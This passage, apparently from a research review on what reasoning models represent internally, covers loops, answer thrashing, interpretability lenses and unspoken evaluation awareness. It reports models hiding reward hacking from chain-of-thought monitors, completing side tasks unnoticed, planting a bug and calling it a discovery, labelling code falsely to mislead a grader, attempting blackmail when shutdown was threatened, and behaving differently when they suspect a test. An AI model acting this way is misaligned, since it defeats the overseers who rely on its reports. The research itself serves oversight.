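Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small model trained from scratch on walks through graphs. Each graph has a start, a junction and several paths from the junction, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, a training walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. They then had one in every thousand training walks only alternate between the start and the junction. As a loop continued, the probability of going back to the start rose towards 1 in the model trained with these examples, but stayed roughly constant without them.

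A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. One full cycle, from the start to the junction and back, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in a shuttling walk. Each completed cycle therefore multiplies the odds that this is a shuttling walk by about 4.8:

odds after k cycles ≈ 0.001 × (1 / 0.21)^k

Those odds correspond to a probability of 0.1 per cent before the first cycle, 71 per cent after five cycles and 98 per cent after seven. A model that had learned its training data perfectly would assign the loop the same rising probabilities, so the rise alone does not show that something inside the model has broken. Ordinary training text also contains a few passages that repeat many times, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that these could have the same effect on real models.

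The model's attention also changes. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found that attention went mostly to the first tokens of the context and the most recent ones. Once the recent text is all repetition, the model produces the next token mainly from that repetition and so extends it.

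### What starts a loop

Pipis and colleagues identify two causes, both from imperfect learning. In the first, the step that would make progress is hard to learn, while an easy step backwards is available. Suppose five paths leave the junction and the model can't tell which one leads to the goal. It splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. Going back to the start still has 0.3, so it is the most likely step, and a greedy model takes it every time. The trained model behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

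The other cause is that small errors persist. In a second version of the task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random, so each path should have had a probability of 0.2. The model's probabilities were off by about 0.05, and its top choice was the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second choice was the same on 60 per cent. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model wasn't simply copying its earlier moves. Under greedy decoding, it kept going down the same dead ends and reached the goal in 44 per cent of cases. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, it reached the goal in about 99 per cent.

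These causes imply different things about what the model holds internally. If it never learned to pick the right path, there is probably no hidden answer to recover. If small errors keep sending it down the same path, it can already solve the problem and only needs a small intervention to get off that path.

One of the real loops looks like a case of the harder step. The problem randomly pairs twelve letters to form six two-letter words and asks for the probability that the last word in alphabetical order contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, began sensibly and then kept restating that each word is two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text where the final loop began and gave it to the larger model, QwQ-32B. None of QwQ-32B's five greedy continuations looped, while all five of the small model's own continuations from the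 same point did. QwQ-32B produced only two distinct texts across its five continuations. One reached the correct answer and the other missed a case.

So the text up to that point didn't force a loop, since a better model could carry on from it. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model with more randomness and had GPT-5 check them for the insights needed to solve the problem. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations and 1 of the small model's. At a temperature of 1, which adds more randomness, the counts were 32 and 8. The small model could still reach a useful idea from that point, though it rarely did. The test covers a single problem and starts where the loop begins, so it doesn't show what the model could do after a hundred repetitions.

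A loop can also begin after a model has given its answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models often found an answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating sentences about how they would present it. They looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, apparently because they reached an answer more often on the easy ones. The answer appears before the loop, so an overseer can still read it.

Repetition alone doesn't show what is happening inside the model. The model may hold something it has no way to write, hold something that a stronger tendency overrides, or have lost track of the task. The seahorse emoji is an especially good example of the first possibility.

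### Content without a token: the seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but many models in 2025 stated that there was. When a user asked for it, they output a fish or a horse, then a correction and an apology, then another attempt, sometimes dozens of times. The AI researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to explain this in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). The middle layers combine "seahorse" with "emoji", much as they would combine "fish" with "emoji" to produce a fish. The vocabulary has a token for the fish emoji but none for a seahorse emoji, so the last step produces a nearby token instead.

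The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang, that the model can build a vector for "seahorse plus emoji" but the unembedding matrix has no such entry.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose a state has three components, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", with values of 1, 0.8 and 2. The final step multiplies these by each token's own values and adds up the results:

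| Token | Sea creature, horse, emoji | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0 | 47% |
| Horse emoji | 0, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 39% |
| The word "seahorse" | 1, 1, 0 | 1.8 | 14% |

A seahorse emoji, with values of 1, 1 and 1, would have scored 3.8 and come first. Without one, the fish scores highest. When the model runs again, its context contains a fish where its text had announced a seahorse. The model tries to correct this mismatch, but it builds much the same vector and outputs a wrong emoji again.

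The logit lens can only show that the combination is present. One could test whether it causes the wrong emoji by adding an invented token to the vocabulary, with an entry made by replacing "fish" with "seahorse" in the fish emoji's entry. If the explanation is right, the model should output the new token.

The loop requires both a missing token and a model that represents the emoji as existing. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked this up from the many people who wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, or inferred it from the other sea animals that have emojis. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) treats the case as a vocabulary gap, but newer models with the same gap can avoid the loop by answering correctly. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an informal poll by an AI company, GPT-5.4 and four other models all answered that there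 is no such emoji.

A monitor that read only the output would notice this failure immediately and could work out most of what was wrong. It could tell from the user's question and the model's own corrections that the model was trying to write a seahorse emoji, and it could check a list of emojis to see that none exists. It couldn't tell whether the model had the right concept in its middle layers or had confused seahorses with fish, but that difference matters little here.

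The failure is easy to spot because a fish is obviously not a seahorse. Schulz's alien reasoning, in which a model uses concepts people don't have, could produce the same mismatch without any visible sign. The last step would pick the nearest ordinary word, and the resulting sentence would read normally and might not prompt the model to correct it. Nobody has shown this happening, but if it did, the text would be uninformative because the vocabulary was too small.

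### Content that something overrides: answer thrashing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), its report on testing the model, describes a failure during training that Anthropic calls answer thrashing. While reasoning about a maths or science question, the model works out that one answer is correct, writes a different one, notices the mismatch, and repeats the cycle. In the published example, it derives 24, keeps writing 48, and remarks in its reasoning that it keeps doing this. Anthropic also reported the behaviour in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

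Anthropic's explanation is that the training data gave the answer as 48 instead of the correct 24, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. The model's reasoning leads to 24 each time it works through the problem, but a habit stored in its weights favours 48 when it has to write the number. Unlike the seahorse, 24 has a token in the vocabulary, so the model can express the answer.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders and found that features associated with panic and anxiety were active during these episodes. This is fairly weak evidence about what the model knows. Such features may mark a run as troubled, but they don't identify the number the model represents just before it writes 48. Separate probes for the next number and the final answer, like those of Han and colleagues, would be more informative. If the final-answer probe gave 24 while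 the next-number probe gave 48, the two answers would be competing inside the model at that moment. If both gave 48, the model might be losing the correct answer each time and deriving it again from the question.

The model's comment on its own mistake doesn't settle this either. Its context contains a derivation that ends in 24 and a sentence that gives the answer as 48, so it can spot the contradiction by reading. The unsteered models that corrected a steered model's off-topic text also found the errors by reading.

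An output-based monitor that could read the model's reasoning would detect answer thrashing and could find the right answer by checking the derivation. It could not determine why the model kept writing 48, because the cause lies in the training data and the weights. An investigator might find the cause faster by looking up the question in the answer key than by studying the activations.

A monitor that saw only the final answer would find the conflict much harder to detect, because a single wrong number looks just like an ordinary mistake. The same could happen if the model answered without writing its reasoning. The faulty label would still favour 48, and the model might never derive 24. Answer thrashing shows so clearly in the text because the problem takes several written steps and the model keeps going back to them.

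### Has a looping model lost the task?

Duan and colleagues provide the best evidence that something does collapse inside a looping model. They compared the model's state at the same token in successive cycles of a loop, for example at each "But" that opened a paragraph. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the states grew more alike with each cycle until their cosine similarity was almost 1 and the distance between them was nearly zero. Simple classifiers told looping states from normal ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy in both models tested.

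The model's internal states hardly change from one cycle of repeated text to the next, which is good evidence against one kind of hidden reasoning. If the model were working towards an answer while its text repeated, its states would have to change, because each cycle would start from a later stage of the work.

However, the result doesn't show that the task is gone. If the state still held the whole question but the model did nothing with it, the state would also look the same in every cycle. Similarity between cycles measures how much the state changes and gives very little information about what it contains. The classifiers don't help much either, since they separate looping from normal reasoning, which a count of repeated phrases could also do.

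A model caught in a loop must still hold part of the task, because later text can't change the vectors at the question's tokens. But the model could stop using them. If attention goes increasingly to the repeated text, the state at the current token may contain less and less about the question.

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried removing repeated text from what the model can attend to. Models normally store the vectors that attention needs for each past token to avoid recomputing them. When LoopGuard detects a loop, it deletes the stored vectors for the repeated text. It keeps those for the first 32 tokens, for a small sample of the older context, and for some of the recent text that didn't repeat.

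On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 93.5 to 100 per cent of runs with their full context and in 1.3 to 2.7 per cent with LoopGuard. This suggests that the repeated text kept the models looping, and that they could stop once it was deleted. But they seem to have kept returning to loops, since an average run needed nearly five deletions.

It is less clear that the models returned to the task. A run counted as a loop only if it nearly reached the 2,500-token limit, so one that stopped early with a useless answer counted as a success. Runs with LoopGuard averaged about 1,300 to 1,450 tokens. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models finishing naturally, but for these prompts they report repetition and length, not whether the answers were right. Accuracy on a separate question-answering test was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full context, but that test wasn't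 designed to cause loops. Even a correct answer after a deletion wouldn't show that the looping state had kept the task, because the model could have recovered it from the remaining tokens.

None of these studies tested directly whether a model's internal state still holds the task once the model is stuck in a loop. The number loops that Duan and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, because two different square-root calculations can both end in an endless row of zeros, which makes their recent text identical. A researcher could train a probe to tell from the state at the hundredth zero which root the model was computing. If the probe failed, patching that state into a fresh run might still reveal information that the probe couldn't read.

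An output-based monitor would detect such a loop, but it couldn't distinguish a model whose internal states still represented the task from one whose states no longer did, because the zeros would look the same. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because the monitor can stop the run, go back to the last useful sentence and try again with more randomness or a better model, as Pipis and colleagues did with QwQ-32B. The difference would matter more to an investigator who wanted to know what the model had been about to do when it got stuck.

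### Warnings before the repetition starts

The activations might be more useful earlier on. Duan and colleagues found that models often go round in circles before they repeat themselves word for word. The sentences still differ, but their internal states fall into the same few clusters. To catch this stage, the researchers gave each sentence a score x from a linear classifier on the model's last layer and kept a running total:

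S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

The constant r is the average score in runs that don't loop, so the total stays near zero during normal reasoning and climbs when scores stay high. The method raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it predicted 64 to 76 per cent of loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began.

The monitor also raised a false alarm in 24 to 34 per cent of normal runs, which is a lot if an alarm can stop a run. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 runs are going to loop. With the figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (76 per cent of loops caught and false alarms in 28 per cent of normal runs), the monitor would catch 38 of the 50 loops and interrupt 266 of the 950 normal runs. At that rate, it would make more sense to check the text after an alarm than to stop the model.

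Reading the text might work just as well. Duan and colleagues trace the warning signal to a surge of sentences that begin with words such as "But" and "Wait", and to remarks that the model can't solve the problem but will try again. A program could count those without access to the activations. The paper's main results compare the detector only with a simpler version of itself, so they don't show whether the internal signal appears before the visible one.

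## Fluent reasoning that omits what the model represents

Reasoning that leaves out what drives the behaviour can look normal, unlike loops and ciphers, and an experiment at OpenAI showed that training can produce it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could earn its reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it would do this, and a weaker model monitored this text. Shi, Tifft and Xing cite the main result in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), which is that monitoring the chain of thought caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while monitoring only the actions caught 60 per cent.

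Baker and colleagues then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the reasoning. The model went on cheating but learned to leave the intention out. To see why, suppose cheating earns 1 point, an honest attempt at a hard problem earns 0.3 on average, and a flagged chain of thought loses 1 point. Cheating openly then earns nothing, an honest attempt earns 0.3, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1.

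Later work found that reasoning can become less revealing without such a penalty. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zolkowski and colleagues in which instructions in the prompt cut a monitor's detection rate from about 96 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6's reasoning mentioned the side task 26 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

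Anthropic tries to keep rewards from depending on the reasoning text, but a technical error made them depend on it in fewer than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Anthropic says one possible cause of the omissions is that Opus 4.6 learned partly from reasoning written by earlier Claude models. Their training could have penalised some kinds of content, and Opus 4.6 may have inherited the habit of leaving it out. Despite the omissions, Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in only 18 per cent of runs.

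These studies compare what a model writes with what it does or was told to do. Finding out what it represents as it writes requires examining its activations.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an earlier layer as if it arranged its information in the same way as the last one. The Jacobian lens first converts the earlier state into the last layer's arrangement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, defines the conversion as an average of derivatives:

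J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the state after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's state at that position or a later one. The derivative measures how much each number in the final state moves when each number in the earlier state moves slightly. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. The reading is then

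lens_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the final step maps the first to "orange" and the second to "fake". If the later layers normally swap the two numbers, a middle-layer state of (2, 0) will tend to produce "fake". The logit lens would give "orange", but the Jacobian lens would apply the swap first and give "fake".

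A state's effect on the output depends on how the model uses it in a given prompt. Averaging across prompts keeps the general tendency, so the top words are those the state would make the model more likely to write across many contexts, now or later. This helps in studying what a model leaves out, since the model may never write those words in the text at hand. A translation step trained to match the model's output is less useful here because the researchers found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the unwritten steps.

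The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A few lens directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal state. The lens is designed to find information that is ready to be put into words, so it could miss a disposition that affects the model's behaviour but is not ready to be stated. The researchers accept that it might not detect sufficiently practised misbehaviour.

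To test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses what the lens reads, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". In a wider test, they split each concept's vector into a part that lens directions could express, typically 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

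### Concepts the model doesn't write down

The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence correctly. Partway through "crookedly", the top lens word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes also ranked high. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". Without such instructions, the target words almost never appeared in the readings.

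The copied text therefore contains nothing about the calculation that the model did while copying. But an overseer who reads the prompt knows what the model was told to think about. The cases from Anthropic's safety audits are closer to real oversight because nobody had told the model what to represent.

In one audit, an automated investigator invited Claude Opus 4.5 to look up anything it liked. The model searched for recent interpretability research, and the investigator returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored these results and described made-up research progress. The lens gave "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at a position inside the false results. The model seems to have classified the results as a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it) without telling the user. An output-based monitor with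 the full log could have seen that the reply didn't match the search results, but it would have had to guess whether the model had misread them, made something up or distrusted them.

In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before any word suggesting deception had appeared in its text. The planted bug would show up in a log of the model's actions, so the lens mainly helps here by giving an earlier warning. The researchers selected these cases, so they don't show how often such readings occur or how often they would be false alarms.

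A more systematic experiment had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of options, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. The researchers then began its reply with the option it had rejected, and in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they began the reply with a false statement instead, the model defended it in only 3 per cent of cases. Right after the rejected choice, the lens showed a strong "BUT", which was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option. A reader of the argument would see no sign of this conflict. The "BUT" is good evidence that the conflict can be decoded, but only weak evidence that the model uses it, because it had no visible effect on the argument.

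### Models trained to misbehave

Two deliberately misaligned models provide a better test because the researchers know what training put in them. They made the first by fine-tuning a model on documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks, rewarding it in coding environments where it learned to cheat, and then giving it safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they started the reply with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" ranked in the lens's top ten. Even for a harmless request, such as a credit-card number checker, the lens showed these words in the misaligned versions, while it showed "code" and "request" in the clean version.

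The words were already common after the fine-tuning on documents, before any reward for cheating, which makes them harder to interpret as a sign of intention. A model that has just been trained on many documents about cheating on code may associate coding with deception whether or not it plans to deceive. But the signal grew once the model had learned to cheat and shrank somewhat after safety training, so it partly follows the behaviour.

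Developers trained the second model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model also learned to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model.

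For that multiplication question, the text gives no clue to the hidden aim, because the aim doesn't affect the answer. An output-based monitor would need a prompt that triggers the habit, such as a request for a recipe. An auditor using the lens can do without such a prompt, but must recognise which words matter. "Reward" and "bias" appeared alongside unremarkable words such as "assistant" and "chat", and the researchers knew in advance which two were relevant.

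### Turning an activation into a description

A list of words leaves the auditor to guess how they fit together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write whole descriptions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and describes it in text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

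loss = average of ‖h − reconstruct(describe(h))‖²

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions from which the second model can reconstruct the activation, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. This is useful because nobody knows the correct description, and the training doesn't require one.

Quality is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction recovers. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect recovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

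The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the scores rose. With the summaries, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two models probably weren't using a private code. The descriptions do contain invented details, and the researchers put more trust in broad themes that recur at neighbouring tokens.

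Audits of Anthropic's models before release used a method that describes a model's internal states in words. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The descriptions presented this line as meant to mislead a grader, an intention the model's text never mentioned. A careful reader of the script could have found the macro and the false label, but the descriptions added a motive, which is harder to verify.

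Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar motive in Opus 4.6 by intervening on its activations. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations stated that it knew even numbers earned one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one prompt token, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, which is good evidence that the description captured information the model was using. In ordinary oversight, however, the formula in the prompt and the even answer would already suggest the same explanation.

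Another audit shows how an internal reading could easily be mistaken for a plan to deceive. Investigators gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy. Separately, tracing influence between features suggested that the model had worked out 491 from the question and relied on that. In a similar scenario, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result arrived, apparently because the system prompt called the tool's output private. An auditor who saw "hiding" and then an undisclosed substitution might have wrongly concluded that the model had planned the substitution as a deception.

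The method also helped find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, without explaining why. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious cue in the message, and well before the reply. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

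In a final test, language-model agents investigated a version of the model that tries to please reward models. Agents with access to the descriptions could discover this hidden aim without searching the model's training data. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its mentions of reward-model bias might come partly from knowledge in its own weights rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it matters much more for a claim about what the model represented at a particular token.

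### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers judge a model partly by how it behaves in simulated emergencies, and the results mean less if the model treats the emergency as a test. Such a model may state its suspicion in its reasoning, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. If it doesn't, people reading the reasoning may wrongly conclude that the model believed the emergency was real.

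In one well-known scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut it down the same day. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 related tokens from the model's middle layers, the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

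The words that the lens found thus contribute to the model's good behaviour, although the model still refused to blackmail in 93 per cent of runs after their removal, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing 28 directions could also have disturbed other reasoning that depends on words such as "experiment" and "false". Before the removal, the model's written reasoning stated the suspicion in most runs, so this experiment is stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than that its reasoning omits it.

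Anthropic studied unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6. It built one steering vector by taking the difference between the activations for a prompt describing a simulated test and those for a prompt describing an ordinary conversation. It then subtracted this vector while the model ran the blackmail scenario. To look for this awareness, it sampled 50 tokens from each response and passed their activations to an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Another model checked the oracle's answers for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test.

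The unsteered model showed very high rates of unspoken awareness, including in many transcripts that never mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated stated awareness. Unspoken awareness fell substantially but stayed fairly high. A developer who steers a model to make a test more convincing therefore can't tell from the text whether the steering worked. Duzan and Stickland's small experiment similarly suggested that steering can change what the reasoning mentions without changing the decision.

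With steering, Opus 4.6's rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes all stayed near zero. In broader audits, subtracting the same vector moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests from users or system prompts. This may mean the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that asking "is this a test?" is one way the model recognises misuse attempts, and that it would do this in real use too.

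Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken awareness of being tested more widely in Opus 4.6, on 16 evaluations. They described the activations at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. If each description had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, this rule would produce false alarms in about 5 per cent of transcripts. In real coding sessions, which provide a check, the method flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

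The rate was above 5 per cent on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of them the model never said it was aware of being evaluated. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. The measure therefore seems to track something real, though the researchers warn that it is useful only for comparisons. Some of the evaluations are also public exams, and a description such as "GPQA-style question" counted as awareness. A model that recognises a famous exam's format while solving a chemistry problem isn't necessarily hiding anything, because the prompt didn't ask about the format and recognising it doesn't change the answer.

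### Figures for newer models

The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has a section on unspoken awareness. According to a summary titled *Evaluation Awareness*, internal readings suggested that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. The figures for individual turns were much lower:

| What Anthropic found in a turn | Share of turns |
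|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated awareness only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The internal readings clearly showed awareness in 7.6 per cent of turns, and the text stated it in about one in seven of those. But in the 1.1 per cent of turns where the model stated its suspicion, the readings clearly showed it only about a quarter of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same weakness in the blackmail scenario, where even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. An overseer who replaced the text with the internal readings would lose some of the plainest evidence.

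*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), quoting Anthropic's November 2026 system card, reports that the rate has risen in the latest models. A judge model rated each audit transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that internal signs that the model suspected a test were connected to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. They may also include transcripts in which the model stated its suspicion.

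cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how common the awareness is but not how it changes behaviour. An overseer can measure part of that from outputs alone. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the test was a single added line telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57 versus 53 per cent). The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from one environment. They do show that a model can now behave much better when someone tells it that it is in a test. Internal readings would be needed to find the cases where nobody tells it and it works this out for itself.

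### Influences that the reasoning carries without naming

Much of the evidence that reasoning leaves things out comes from experiments with hints. Researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question and look at the cases where the model switches to B. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, they call it unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80 per cent of such chains failed the test, but they questioned what this result means.

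A hint can change an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate the two routes, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and chains of thought from different runs and recorded the probability p of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

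"Hinted reasoning" is a chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning, 0.30 with the hint alone and 0.35 with the hinted reasoning alone. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive in all three models on all three sets of questions. The text therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already reached.

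In the supplier example from the start, the note about the boss's preference might slant the three paragraphs on price and delivery, which might lead the model to pick the second supplier. The paragraphs would then be a real part of how it reached its decision, but an overseer who read them still wouldn't learn about the note. The study is evidence against the claim that such reasoning is fake, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor can rely on that reasoning.

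Sampling more chains sometimes produced a mention of the hint. With 16 samples per question, gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the professor at least once about 90 per cent of the time, while the other two small models did so less than 50 per cent of the time. Extra samples barely helped the small models when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava see the improvement as a sign that single chains are incomplete summaries. An overseer could also use repeated sampling as a simple check that needs no activations, though it would only catch influences the model mentions in at least some samples.

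The study used an inaccurate judge model to decide whether a chain mentioned the hint. The judge had a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent, so it missed most real mentions. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and the findings held.

### Recovering a hidden instruction from the reasoning

Shi and colleagues showed that a monitor can often infer an influence that is never stated in the reasoning. They gave eight open-weight reasoning models system prompts that contained a hidden directive and banned referring to instructions. Each of the 100 tasks had two versions with the same user prompt. One version had a harmless directive, such as using British English, and the other had a harmful directive, such as promoting an invented investment product.

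A keyword search checked the reasoning for open references to the instructions or the ban. Several models broke the ban more often when the directive was harmful, by about 14 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the reasoning and guessed what the model had been told to do. In chains where the search found no open references, the monitor named the specific target of the harmful directive 82.1 per cent of the time. On runs without any directive, its guesses matched a target in 11.7 per cent of cases, so most of its success came from the text rather than from guessing likely targets.

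On matched cases, the monitor also identified 80.6 per cent of the targets from the chain of thought, compared with 58.2 per cent from the final answer alone. A keyword search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that the chain of thought is uninformative.

The monitor flagged 94.7 per cent of the harmful chains that passed the keyword search, but also 64.7 per cent of the harmless ones. These runs did contain a hidden directive, so the flags weren't strictly false, but an overseer looking for harm would have had to sort through many harmless runs.

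The task probably helped, because a model that has to promote an investment product must at some point reason about the product, and the directive in its prompt specified how. Further tests suggested that harmful directives stood out mainly because they conflicted with the expert persona the model was playing. By contrast, a model that suspects it is being tested can act on that suspicion by behaving well, and good behaviour with sensible reasons needs no further explanation. This may be why the evidence for internal readings is strongest for unspoken evaluation awareness.

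Shi and colleagues also found a steering vector for concealment. Adding it to MiniMax-M2.5 made the model conceal directives it would otherwise have mentioned, and subtracting it made the model mention directives it would otherwise have concealed. The vectors derived from harmless and harmful directives were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.80. A monitor that looked for this direction might therefore detect that a model was following an instruction to conceal something, but it would have trouble distinguishing a harmless directive, such as a style guide, from a harmful one, such as an instruction to commit fraud.

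### How often written and decoded steps agree

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well models' reasoning text agreed with their internal states. They chose three tasks with an expected strategy and checked whether each model stated the strategy in its chain of thought and whether a linear probe found it in the activations. For two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?", the strategy was to identify the spouse first. For questions that included a misleading hint, it was to rely on the hint, and for multiplication problems, it was to add the partial products that the model had written down.

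The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for cases where the probe finds the strategy and one for cases where it doesn't. Each F1 score is

F1 = 2 × agreements / (2 × agreements + disagreements)

| Task and model | In the activations but not the text | In the text but not the activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 32.0% | 0.467 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 42.9% | 0.511 |
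| Two-step questions, Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 54.3% | 0.448 |
| Hints, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | 4.6% | 0.595 |
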